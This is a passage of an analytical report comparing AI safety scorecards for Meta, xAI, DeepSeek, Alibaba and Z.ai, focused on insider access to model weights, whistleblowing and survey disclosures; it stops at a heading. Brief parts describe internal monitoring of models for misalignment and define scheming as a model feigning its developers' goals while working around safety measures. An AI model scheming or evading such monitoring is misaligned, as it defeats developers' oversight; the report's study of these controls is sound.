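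In Governance, staff found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek in either edition and no reports of retaliation in 2026, yet DeepSeek's score still dropped from 1.14 to below 0.7. Z.ai's governance grade fell from D to F and Alibaba's from D+ to D-. In Risk Assessment, all three Chinese companies fell to an F, while Anthropic and OpenAI both went from B to C+. Stricter marking is the likelier explanation for a good part of the decline, because it would be odd for so many companies to get worse together. The panel had also changed, with two reviewers leaving and one joining. Some of the fall in Risk Assessment may be due to what companies published about newer models, such as DeepSeek's V3.2, which the panel considered in place of R1.

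Nobody outside the institute can separate these causes properly without the individual grades. DeepSeek's three governance grades (D+, D and F) do not by themselves show that its governance got worse.

### Where security enters the Index

The Future of Life Institute says, as it did in Winter 2025, that its method cannot assess what companies invest in protecting model weights. Instead, the Institute looks at how they assess cybersecurity risks from their models.

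An evaluation of cyber capabilities tests whether a model could help someone break into other people's systems, not how well the company protects its own. A company could run excellent evaluations of this kind and still let half its engineers download the model's weights. If anything, a high score makes the model more attractive to steal.

The Index formally covers security under Safety Frameworks. One of that domain's four indicators, Risk Treatment, covers containment (which the institute explains as controlling access to models), safeguards in deployment, and evidence that a model is safe. A reviewer who weighted everything equally would give containment a third of a quarter of a sixth of the total, or about 1.4%. Containment measures make up roughly three times that share of SaferAI's overall score. Since the Index's reviewers choose their own weights, containment's actual share of the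 Index score could be larger, or zero.

The table lists what the sheets for Risk Treatment and Risk Governance hold on security, access and oversight.

| Company | Security and access | Oversight and audit |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Identity controls, rate limits, abuse monitoring and logging, all aimed at users of a model | Chief AI Officer approves deployment; board oversees compliance, with no stated power over deployment; no audit function; an AI Security Team |
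| xAI | Safety training, system prompts and filters; some functions limited to trusted parties | "Risk owners", but no named decision-maker or oversight body; no audit function |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | No framework; text of a Chinese industry commitment on encryption, access controls and system monitoring | Same commitment, on naming a leader for AI security and preparing for incidents |
| Z.ai | As for DeepSeek and Alibaba | As for DeepSeek and Alibaba, plus a product-safety team of ten or more technical staff |

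The sheets for Meta and xAI contain nothing about protecting model weights. The mitigations they list are meant to stop customers from misusing a model. Logging customer accounts, for example, would help catch a user who asks for malware but wouldn't record an employee copying files from a training cluster.

Part of this gap comes from the sheets rather than the companies' policies. The staff summary of version 2 of Meta's framework links to the framework and describes Meta's plans for refusals and monitoring in detail, but it omits Meta's claim to protect its weights from insiders as well as outsiders and its promise of heightened access controls. The xAI summary omits less, because xAI's August 2025 text contained little more than a general claim about information security standards. A reviewer who read only the sheets could not have known that Meta's framework addressed insiders while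 xAI's hardly mentioned security.

The staff treated security as relevant and quoted the EU Code's security measures, including the one on insider threats, next to the company entries. Where a framework gives security a prominent place, the sheets record it. For Google DeepMind, they list the RAND security level that goes with each dangerous capability, a mapping that a reviewer praised. For OpenAI, they record regular checks of security controls by outside auditors. The panel therefore had some information on security, but it concerned the leading companies.

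The Existential Safety domain mentions insiders explicitly. The institute wants companies to have reliable protocols that would stop insiders from using superintelligent systems to seize political power, and detailed plans for defending against terrorist groups and well-resourced states before critically dangerous systems exist. These two criteria come closer to insider control than anything under Safety Frameworks. But they are part of a long definition that also covers alignment research and mass unemployment, and all five companies got an F for the whole domain, so the grade can't be used to compare them on insider controls. A separate indicator in the same domain covers the monitoring of models in internal use.

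The Index also records two unauthorised changes to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok, in February and May 2025. It lists them under Information Sharing, as the reason xAI began to publish its prompts. xAI thus gets some credit for openness there, but the sheets on its safety framework don't mention this failure of control.

#### Companies that give their weights away

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, so protecting weights from theft matters mainly before a release and for models they keep private. Someone could still tamper with a hosted chatbot whether or not its weights are public.

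The Index counts open weights in a company's favour under support for external safety research, although the containment part of another domain expects companies to keep their weights from outsiders. Staff describe the three companies' releases as giving researchers deep access to their models in practice. The Future of Life Institute reports that two reviewers questioned this in the Winter 2025 edition and suggested that releasing the weights of frontier models might do more harm than good. In the same edition, the institute advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights.

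### Governance and whistleblowing

The governance domain has one indicator on legal structure and three on whistleblowing. For legal structure, the Future of Life Institute looks for legally binding arrangements that let a company put safety before profit. It found none at Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, and describes each only as a "For-profit company".

xAI's entry is longer. Soon after its founding in 2023, xAI became a benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. It gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing it, and went on describing itself in court as a benefit corporation until at least May 2025. SpaceX confirmed in February 2026 that it had bought xAI, in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion.

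Whistleblowing matters for insider controls because an employee who notices misuse needs a safe way to report it, especially if a senior colleague is responsible.

Institute staff, not the panel, score the quality of each company's policy on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, and give 0 where they find no information. The panel then sees these scores in its sheets.

| Part of the policy | Meta | xAI | Alibaba | Z.ai | DeepSeek |
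|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection from retaliation | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Investigations | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Meta does surprisingly well here, only one point behind Anthropic, which leads with 5.7. Meta also gets full marks on the only item that mentions security practice, which covers whether a company protects people who report inadequate risk management or cybersecurity. The other four companies get 0 on it. This is probably the Index's most specific score on anything close to insider control, though it doesn't measure how strong a company's security is.

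Staff based Meta's scores on its public harassment policy and its survey answers. Meta's general whistleblower policy is available to the people it covers but not to the public, and Meta told the institute that it was still developing protocols for AI risks. A good procedure for harassment complaints may not suit a report that someone has too much access to model weights, because the investigator would need to understand the systems involved. Meta got 5 out of 10 for the independence, expertise and resources of its investigators.

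It scored 0 on several other protections. Staff found no separate channel for complaints about senior executives, no way for investigators to question an anonymous reporter, and no statement that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent someone from raising safety concerns. Anthropic and Google each scored 9 on the last of these.

The missing statement matters because Meta enforces non-disparagement agreements. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote *Careless People*, a memoir about the company. Meta argued that she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and each breach would cost her $50,000. Her lawyer later said he could not promote it either. Earlier, the US labour relations board had found confidentiality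 and non-disparagement clauses at Meta unlawfully broad.

The reviewers found that Meta's record did not match its policy, and the institute names the enforcement as the main reason for Meta's low governance grade. Employees who watched Meta pursue Wynn-Williams may well hesitate to report anything that would embarrass the company, even though her book is not about access to AI models and a current employee who reports a security problem internally is in a different position from a former executive who publishes a memoir.

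The evidence on the other four companies is thin. xAI did not complete the new survey, so the institute's staff reused its answers from the previous one. They also recorded a July 2025 leak, in which anonymous xAI employees showed a news outlet documents about a project that asked staff to film their faces to train Grok. Alibaba's entry covers a case from 2021, when the company ignored an employee's internal complaints and then dismissed her after she publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. It also dismissed ten colleagues who had publicised the case. The institute asks reviewers to give the last two years double weight, so a case this old should count for less, but reviewers still cited it.

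Staff found neither a policy nor any report of retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Some reviewers thought there was little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of known incidents. Both companies got an F.

### How reviewers learn about Chinese rules

In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it was scoring companies on norms, such as self-governance and sharing information, that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that China already regulated advanced AI, so Chinese companies had less need of voluntary policies. Since the following edition, reviewers have received a briefing that sorts Chinese rules by how far they bind companies:

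- National laws and regulations can require a security assessment before a service launches. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service.
- Local regulations mostly promote the industry. The Shanghai and Shenzhen rules that do impose duties don't apply to DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, which come under Beijing or Zhejiang province.
- Technical standards are voluntary on paper, but regulators use them to judge compliance with binding rules, so companies tend to follow them.
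- Draft rules and policy documents are not enforceable, but they indicate what the government is likely to require next.

The briefing gives the panel very little information on security or access. For Risk Treatment, the Future of Life Institute finds no binding national or local rule. It mentions a voluntary standard on managing AI risks and guidance calling for strict control of model use to prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction. China's cybersecurity and data laws may well oblige companies to limit staff access to sensitive systems, but the briefing does not connect those laws with the protection of models. The institute states that China has no legal framework to protect whistleblowers. Reviewers who credited Chinese regulation did so mostly for the labelling of AI-generated content and the reporting of incidents.

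The three Chinese companies also get some credit for signing a set of AI safety commitments in 2024 from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The grading sheets quote these commitments, marked as for reference only, in the place where they summarise the safety frameworks of companies that have one. Signatories undertake to encrypt operational data, enforce access controls on it and test their infrastructure for weaknesses. As a result, the Chinese companies' columns contain more text about access control than Meta's or xAI's, but none of it describes what the Chinese companies have done.

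One reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic, but others evidently gave them some credit, since the institute reports that signing raised the companies' scores. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D-, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's own scale, on which a company without a credible framework should get an F. Reviewers gave both companies a little extra credit for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek had signed the same commitments and stayed at an F. Z.ai's team works on jailbreaks and other immediate risks in its products, so the company's D- is not evidence that anyone protects its model weights.

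Z.ai also made a more relevant promise when it signed the Seoul commitments, which mention robust security controls for unreleased weights. The sheets on frameworks quote that passage under Mistral, which is in the same position, but oddly not under Z.ai.

In its recommendations for each of the three Chinese companies, the institute writes that the rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". A reviewer called leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". The criticism seems fair, but the regulatory environment can't explain the differences between the companies. DeepSeek and Z.ai operate under the same national laws, yet Z.ai's total is nearly twice as high. Some of the gap may be because Z.ai answered the survey and DeepSeek did not.

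One could also argue the opposite, that the Index is still too hard on Chinese companies. The institute suggests that they may make few voluntary commitments partly because they deal with regulators in other ways. If so, regulators might know about internal controls that the panel cannot see, as with filings to the EU's AI Office.

### The institute's own campaigns

The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy organisation as well as a rater. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Since the Winter 2025 edition, one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing has been whether a company endorsed that statement. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. In the Winter edition, reviewers acknowledged that Z.ai's leadership had signed the statement.

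The effect on the totals is probably small. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, raising one from an F to an A would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the total. That is more than enough to determine the order of Z.ai and Alibaba, but not enough to bring either close to Meta.

To keep its own views out of the grades, the institute leaves them to outside experts, whom it says it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Its staff still influence the grades, because they select the indicators, write the grading scales, decide which parts of a company's framework go into the summary, and score the whistleblowing policies themselves. The summaries probably matter most for security, as the passages missing from Meta's summary show.

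Some panel members are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that advocates regulation of AI. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal who founded the organisation Evitable, calls companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" on the Future of Life Institute's page for the 2026 edition. Such strong opinions might lower all companies' grades, particularly in Existential Safety, but are less likely to favour one of these five companies over another.

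## What companies disclose when a rater asks them

The Future of Life Institute uses a survey to ask companies about controls they don't describe in public, and passes the answers to its expert panel. In 2026 Meta and Z.ai answered, while xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Z.ai gave the fullest account of the five of its internal monitoring. Only one answer option in the survey, though, concerns limits on which employees can use a model.

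### Who answers

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey has 35 questions: 16 on whistleblowing, 7 on safety testing by outsiders before release, 3 on internal deployment (use of a model inside the company) and 9 on safety practices and teams. The form gives the total as 34, which was the number in the Winter 2025 survey. The institute apparently didn't update the total after adding a question about the independence of outside testers.

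Most questions are multiple choice, and companies can skip any of them. Companies had about six weeks to reply. The institute publishes the answers in full, so outsiders can compare them with other evidence. Because it asks companies to leave out anything confidential, a company that won't discuss its access controls in public has no reason to discuss them in its answers.

xAI had answered since the first edition in late 2024. For Winter 2025, five of the eight rated companies responded, according to Fortune (2025). xAI and Z.ai were among them, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not. Announcing that edition for the institute, Cumming (2025), in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, wrote that five companies had taken part "for the first time". Since xAI had taken part before, this probably means that the total had never been so high. In Summer 2026 five of nine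 companies answered, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out. The institute doesn't rate Microsoft or Amazon, so it has no answers from either.

### Z.ai's answers

Z.ai has no published safety framework, so its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey are the main source on its internal controls. The company said it has formal risk management for models in wide internal use, with less strict requirements than for public release. It also ticked four of the five safeguards that the survey listed for such use.

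| Safeguard for wide internal use | Z.ai's answer | Whose behaviour it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Measures against misuse while the model is running | Ticked | Mainly employees' |
| Time-limited access to helpful-only models, for staff with a research need | Not ticked | Employees' |
| Logs of all inputs and outputs, kept for at least 30 days | Ticked | Both |
| Analysis of all internal use for harmful or unexpected activity | Ticked | Both |
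| Live monitoring, with automatic changes to suspicious outputs | Ticked | Mainly the model's |

Z.ai left one safeguard unticked, and it is the only one that limits which employees can use a model. The empty box could mean that Z.ai has no such limit, keeps no helpful-only models, or has an access rule that didn't match the institute's wording.

Z.ai's logging could be valuable, but it covers only use through the company's own systems, not what an employee does elsewhere with copied weights. Z.ai also didn't explain who reads the logs or whether the people who run the system can delete them.

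On incident response, Z.ai ticked all five measures on offer:

- It can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours.
- It can quickly tighten a model's safeguards or switch off particular functions.
- It has held at least one live emergency drill in the past year.
- It has a written response plan, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.
- It has 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular kinds of risk.

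No other company ticked any of these, although OpenAI and Anthropic described or linked to their own arrangements instead. Quickly rolling a live model back to an earlier version would help if an employee had tampered with it, but not if someone had stolen its weights.

Some of Z.ai's other answers are hard to assess. It reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, but it hasn't published a threshold. It also has an internal plan for keeping much more advanced AI under control, which it hasn't published because the field is changing quickly and many solutions remain uncertain. It stated directly that it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

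### Meta's answers

Judging by the published responses, Meta answered roughly 15 of the 35 questions. Z.ai answered a similar number, but mostly because its replies on whistleblowing and outside testing let it skip the follow-up questions. Meta left blank many questions that applied to it.

Meta's fullest answers were on whistleblowing. It told the institute that its investigators can look into senior managers and hire outside experts without management's approval. Its protection against retaliation also covers suppliers and vendors with access to company systems, who can be insiders too. Under the AI protocol that Meta is still developing, all reports would ultimately go to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who thought the AI division gave too many people access to a model would therefore be reporting the problem to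 the division's head, among others.

Meta appears to have skipped the question about whether its employment or severance agreements contain clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. This was one of the more important questions for Meta to answer, because it has enforced such an agreement against a former executive. Meta also gave no deadlines for investigations.

On outside testing, Meta disclosed that it had given at least one evaluator a helpful-only or base model, with a limit on the number of queries. It left blank whether it logs what evaluators do. An evaluator with that access could misuse it much as an employee could, so logging would be a sensible control. However, the institute presents not logging as a way of "protecting evaluator IP", so a company can hardly address both concerns with one answer. Google DeepMind chose the option of not logging.

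Meta answered one of the three questions on internal deployment, reporting that outside testers had finished before the model went into wide use within the company. In its summary, the institute overlooks this and states that only OpenAI disclosed the timing. Meta skipped the other two questions, on testing requirements and safeguards for internal use, which were the survey's most relevant to insider control. It therefore did not say whether it logs employees' use of its models or restricts access to helpful-only versions.

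Meta described its safety framework as "substantially implemented", meaning that most of its policies and safeguards are in operation. The institute asked companies that chose this option to list what was still missing, but Meta listed nothing, so it is unclear whether the framework's "heightened access controls" are fully in place.

On security, Meta named an AI Security Team and linked to a model report. OpenAI used a free-text box at the end of the survey to describe its bug bounty, its grants for security research and its policy on reporting vulnerabilities. Meta and Z.ai left that box blank, and Meta also skipped the question on incident response.

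### xAI's earlier answers

xAI's Winter 2025 answers to the institute, which staff reused in 2026, covered who oversees whistleblowing reports, how independent the investigators are, how employees can report concerns and what protection they have. xAI's overall score for its policy was very low, although staff gave it 10 out of 10 for protecting people who report in good faith and 9 for offering several channels. It scored only 4 for confidentiality.

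The Future of Life Institute also included three questions on internal deployment in its Winter 2025 survey. Staff carried over no answers from xAI on this, so the 2026 panel saw only that staff had found no public plan.

### Monitoring the model or monitoring the staff

Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions, one of the institute's four indicators for Existential Safety, is mainly about the model's behavior. The institute uses it to assess whether a company can detect and prevent misalignment while staff use a model internally. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The institute counts specific plans tied to a model's capabilities, but not general statements.

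Staff found no public plan for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, but they added Z.ai's survey answers. Meta's entry consists of a promise in its framework to give the authorities summaries of the risks from internal use, with faster updates if a model's capabilities rise unusually quickly. The institute notes that Meta doesn't link this directly to misalignment. The entry contains nothing specific about monitoring employees.

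Anthropic's entry, by comparison, explicitly covers people. Once its models reach a certain level of ability in AI research, Anthropic promises to log all critical development activity and use AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". None of the five companies makes a comparable commitment in its entry.

Evidence that a company monitors its models closely is weak evidence that it monitors its staff. Both kinds of monitoring can use the same logs of prompts and outputs, but the company may look for different things in them. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents for actions that may go against the user's intentions, as well as for breaches of its security and compliance rules. The check for actions against the user's intentions would miss an employee who intends harm, because the model would be doing what the employee wanted.

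### Whether answering raises grades

| Company | Survey record, Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | Change in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Started answering | +0.22 |
| Alibaba | Answered neither | -0.11 |
| Z.ai | Answered both | -0.24 |
| xAI | Stopped answering | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | Answered neither | -0.55 |

The changes in Meta's and xAI's scores fit the idea that answering a rater's survey helps a company's score, but both changes have other likely causes. Meta published a new framework, and reviewers criticised xAI over sexualised images that Grok had generated, including images of minors. Alibaba didn't answer either survey, yet its score fell less than Z.ai's.

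Answering the institute's questions can raise a company's score when the institute grades a specific item that the answer addresses. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, yet its policy averaged 5.6 out of 10, almost the same as that of Anthropic, which has a public one. Google DeepMind skipped the whistleblowing section by choosing "No changes since last year", but the institute's staff could use details it had already given them. Z.ai chose the same option and scored zero, so it had presumably never supplied any. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, which helps explain Z.ai's F for governance.

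Z.ai's answers on logging and monitoring counted towards Existential Safety, where it got an F. The answers may have raised its score within that grade, but not enough to give it a better letter than companies for which staff had found nothing. Z.ai also got an F in Risk Assessment after admitting that it had commissioned no outside testing. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had disclosed nothing on the subject, got the same grade. The institute did praise Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers. It also credited Z.ai for measures against internal-deployment threats, but that credit seems to rest largely on Z.ai's own tick-box answers.

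### What the survey could ask

The institute acknowledges it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Multiple-choice questions make this worse, because the institute writes the description of good practice and the company only has to select it. If companies had to describe their logging in their own words, outsiders would have more to check.

The question on internal safeguards also leaves out the teams that are testing or building a model. It covers "broad" deployment, when many teams use a model for normal work. The institute defines access for the testing and building teams separately, as "development access", and does not ask about any safeguards at that stage. Those teams may be small, but they work with unreleased models and probably have the most direct access to them.

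The 2026 form also shows some signs of haste. Its questions on outside testing still listed models from the previous edition, such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but staff recorded the answers under Muse Spark and GLM-5. It is therefore slightly uncertain which model Z.ai meant when it reported no outside testing.

Nearly half the survey is about how employees can report their company, while no question asks how the company protects model weights from its employees. Four additional questions would cover much of the gap:

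1. Must a second person approve any export of an unreleased model's weights?
2. Must a second person approve every change to a live product's system prompt, including changes by senior staff?
3. Do employees need time-limited approval to use a model without safeguards, and does the company log that use?
4. Has anyone independent of the teams that run these controls tested them in the past year?

A company could answer all four questions without naming a system, a person or a security product. Amazon already publishes more detail than this about some of its controls. The main danger is that a thief could learn from a "no" to the first question that bribing one employee might be enough. The institute could reduce that risk by publishing only how many of the four controls each company reports and giving the individual answers to the panel in confidence. It would then have to make an exception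 to its practice of publishing every response in full.

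## Checklists and transparency indices, and how far the raters agree

Only one of the scorecards covering these companies, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), seems to score insider controls separately. It gave Microsoft 67%, Amazon 33% and Meta 0% for protecting model weights, and two of the three items behind those scores concern employees. Two better-known checklists, AI Lab Watch and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, cover weight theft but have no category or indicator for staff access. Every rater that covers both Meta and xAI now puts Meta ahead, but the raters disagree about several other pairs.

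### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, one of which is about protecting unreleased model weights. Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. A company scores 1 on an indicator if it has published enough evidence that it does what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the three indicators on weights, with Anthropic for comparison.

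| Indicator | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps weights in a suitably secure environment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits access to weights to staff whose job requires it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Microsoft earned its points for a secure research environment and an access control protocol. Amazon earned one point for describing how it protects model weights on its cloud service. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon restricts the weights of its own models to the staff who need them, or that it has an insider threat programme "specific to Nova", its main family of models.

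Anthropic was the only one of the sixteen to get the point for an insider threat programme. It also described two-party controls, its term for a two-person rule, but these counted towards the first indicator. It missed the third indicator because it described tools for managing access in its policy but did not specifically state that it restricts access to weights.

Wang and colleagues based these scores only on what companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, a few weeks before Amazon and Microsoft issued their safety frameworks. The access rules and staff monitoring in Amazon's framework might now earn it both missing points. But Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, and much of Amazon's text describes company-wide practice. SaferAI assumed that such practices apply to Amazon's models, but a stricter rater could still give Amazon 33% based on the same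 appendix.

The sixteen companies averaged 17% on weight security, the lowest average for any of the eight commitments, and eleven of them scored zero. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai never signed the commitments, so they have no scores.

The nearest thing to a tracker for the Seoul commitments is METR's list of companies with a published safety policy, which gives no scores. Earlier, in 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave Amazon 58%, Meta 48% and Microsoft 75% in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. They suggested that Microsoft could do more to secure its model weights through multi-party authorisation.

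### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch alone. He worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and his checklist lists actions companies could take to make this less likely. He weights each item by its importance for safety and by how much it reveals about a company. He last updated the site in September 2025, so it is now a historical record. The scores below are from 13 July 2025.

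| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
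| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Weighted total | | 21% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Scheming here means that a model pretends to share its developers' goals while it works around their safety measures.

Most of Meta's 5% comes from safety research, which contributes 3.9 points (28% of 14). xAI gets most of its 3% from sharing information, and Microsoft gets most of its 3% from research. So none of the three totals indicates how good the company's security is.

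The security category rates companies on whether they are preparing to protect their weights and code "even from top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions". This protection, essentially RAND's highest security level (SL5), would need to be in place by the time AI greatly speeds up research and development. In AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do*, from October 2024, Stein-Perlman wrote that companies didn't need to operate at this level yet, but should be able to switch to it quickly, for example within three months. He suggested limits of $10 billion to set up, $10 billion a year to run and a 75% slowdown in research, because a company that would have to stop research altogether could not realistically make the switch.

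Most of the preparation would be physical, such as building or refitting data centres. Stein-Perlman expected AI to help with other security work later, but not to speed up construction much. He also wanted companies to publish their security goals and perhaps summarize the results of outside specialists' attempts to break in.

A 0% therefore means that he found no sign of preparation for a very demanding future standard, and a company with good present-day controls on its staff could still get it. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman wrote that SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time, and that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 unilaterally. SL3 is the first RAND level that covers insiders, so the checklist's security category skips the level most relevant to employee access. In the October 2024 post, he put multiparty access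 controls and limits on uploads in a footnote of less important or more speculative measures.

Stein-Perlman took insiders more seriously in a later post on AI Lab Watch. One of Anthropic's security standards did not require protection against insiders who can request access to systems that process model weights. He objected that the exclusion probably covered many employees, and that many outside attackers can hack an employee. An outsider who takes over an engineer's account gains the engineer's access, so a standard that doesn't protect against the engineer doesn't protect against that outsider either. The argument is convincing, and it applies to any company that claims protection against outside thieves but excludes its own staff.

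Security has a weight of 12% here, compared with the roughly 4.4% that SaferAI gives containment measures. But security hardly affects the ranking, because five of the seven companies scored 0% on it and the highest scorer, Google DeepMind, got 5%.

Stein-Perlman writes on the site that he endorses "the words more than the numbers". When he announced the 2025 version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked what a score of 100%, or 50%, would mean, and called it silly to base scores on guesswork. In reply to an earlier, similar complaint, Stein-Perlman had said the numbers were much better than nothing. That seems right for the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta, but not for the two-point gap between Meta and xAI.

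### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model of the kind behind today's chatbots. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score how much developers disclose about theirs. The latest edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, covers thirteen companies and has 100 indicators:

- 34 on what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power.
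- 30 on the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release.
- 36 on how people use it and how the company monitors and governs that use.

Each indicator is worth one point. A company that doesn't disclose an item gets no point, whatever it does in private. The main exception is that a company that lacks a piece of information can still earn the point by admitting this and naming whoever has it, such as the cloud provider that knows how much energy a training run used. When a contract forbids disclosure, the company generally gets the point if it is clear about the contract.

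| Company | Score out of 100 | Who compiled the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 39 | Amazon |
| DeepSeek | 32 | The researchers |
| Meta | 31 | Meta |
| Alibaba | 26 | The researchers |
| xAI | 14 | The researchers |
| Microsoft | Not scored | Declined to take part |
| Z.ai | Not scored | Did not reply |

The average for all thirteen companies was 41, down from 58 in 2024, and Meta lost 29 points. Some of this fall is due to a harder test. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the editions, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter.

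#### How companies can contest a score

Two members of the team score every indicator independently and settle differences by discussion. They then send the company its draft scores with their reasons. In 2025 companies had a week for a first response, and many followed up with long email exchanges or video calls. On average, a company clarified or corrected about 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

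Gains of that size are much larger than the one-point gap between DeepSeek and Meta. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies that write their own reports and engage more with the process score considerably higher.

For companies that didn't submit a report, the team searched public sources and had an AI agent run the same search separately. The agent found extra information on 8 to 17 indicators per company. On 16 indicators for Alibaba, the people and the agent each missed something the other had found. The team combined both sets of findings before scoring, but the gaps show how easily a careful rater can overlook published information.

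#### What the index covers on security

One indicator measures whether a company discloses how it protects model weights against theft or unauthorised release. Wan and colleagues added it in this edition and based it partly on RAND's work on securing weights. It is worth one point out of 100, which a company earns by describing its measures, however weak they are. The total scores of 39 for Amazon and 14 for xAI are therefore almost useless for comparing how well the two companies guard their weights.

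Other indicators cover disclosure of major security incidents, whistleblower protection, and internal or external oversight of releases. A company can also earn a point for explaining how it organises the employees who build and deploy a model. But no indicator covers which of those employees can copy the weights, whether a second person must approve the copying, or whether the company logs what staff do with its models.

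The index also gives a point for releasing weights openly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the official results page, notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba release their weights but still scored poorly. Publishing weights reveals little about how a company trained the model and nothing about how it protects its unreleased models.

### How the rankings compare

The table puts the overall scores side by side. The scales and dates differ, so only the order within each column means anything.

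| Company | SaferAI, frameworks | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Transparency index, December 2025 | White House commitments, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | 5% | 31 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not rated | 3% | Not rated | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | Not rated | Not rated | 39 | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | 3% | 14 | Not rated |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | 0.47 | 1% | 32 | Not rated |
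| Alibaba | Not rated | 0.87 | Not rated | 26 | Not rated |
| Z.ai | Not rated | 0.88 | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

(In their text, Wang and colleagues give Microsoft 83%, but its indicator scores add up to 22 out of 30, or 73%.)

Four raters cover both Meta and xAI, and all four put Meta ahead. Even this agreement is recent, since the Future of Life Institute ranked xAI above Meta in both of its 2025 editions. DeepSeek comes last on two scorecards but just above Meta on the transparency index. Microsoft is behind Meta on SaferAI's list and AI Lab Watch, but ahead of it on the White House commitments.

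In July 2025, SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind (22% to 20%), while Stein-Perlman scored Meta far below Google DeepMind (5% to 21%). Because both sets of scores date from the same month, events in between can't explain the difference.

The weights affect the size of the gap, but they can't explain the reversal either. Google DeepMind beats Meta in all seven of Stein-Perlman's categories, so it would stay ahead however he weighted them. The reversal must come from differences in what the raters look at.

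SaferAI judged only the two companies' frameworks, and Meta's scored well because its threat scenarios were concrete. Stein-Perlman points out on AI Lab Watch that Google DeepMind's framework presents its planned safeguards as recommendations. That hedging probably lowered its SaferAI score.

Unlike SaferAI, Stein-Perlman also counts what companies have done, including testing their models and publishing research. Risk assessment and safety research together account for about 11.5 points of the 16-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta on his list. Meta's plan was fairly good by SaferAI's standards, but Stein-Perlman found very little evidence of the work he wanted to see.

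#### Security on its own

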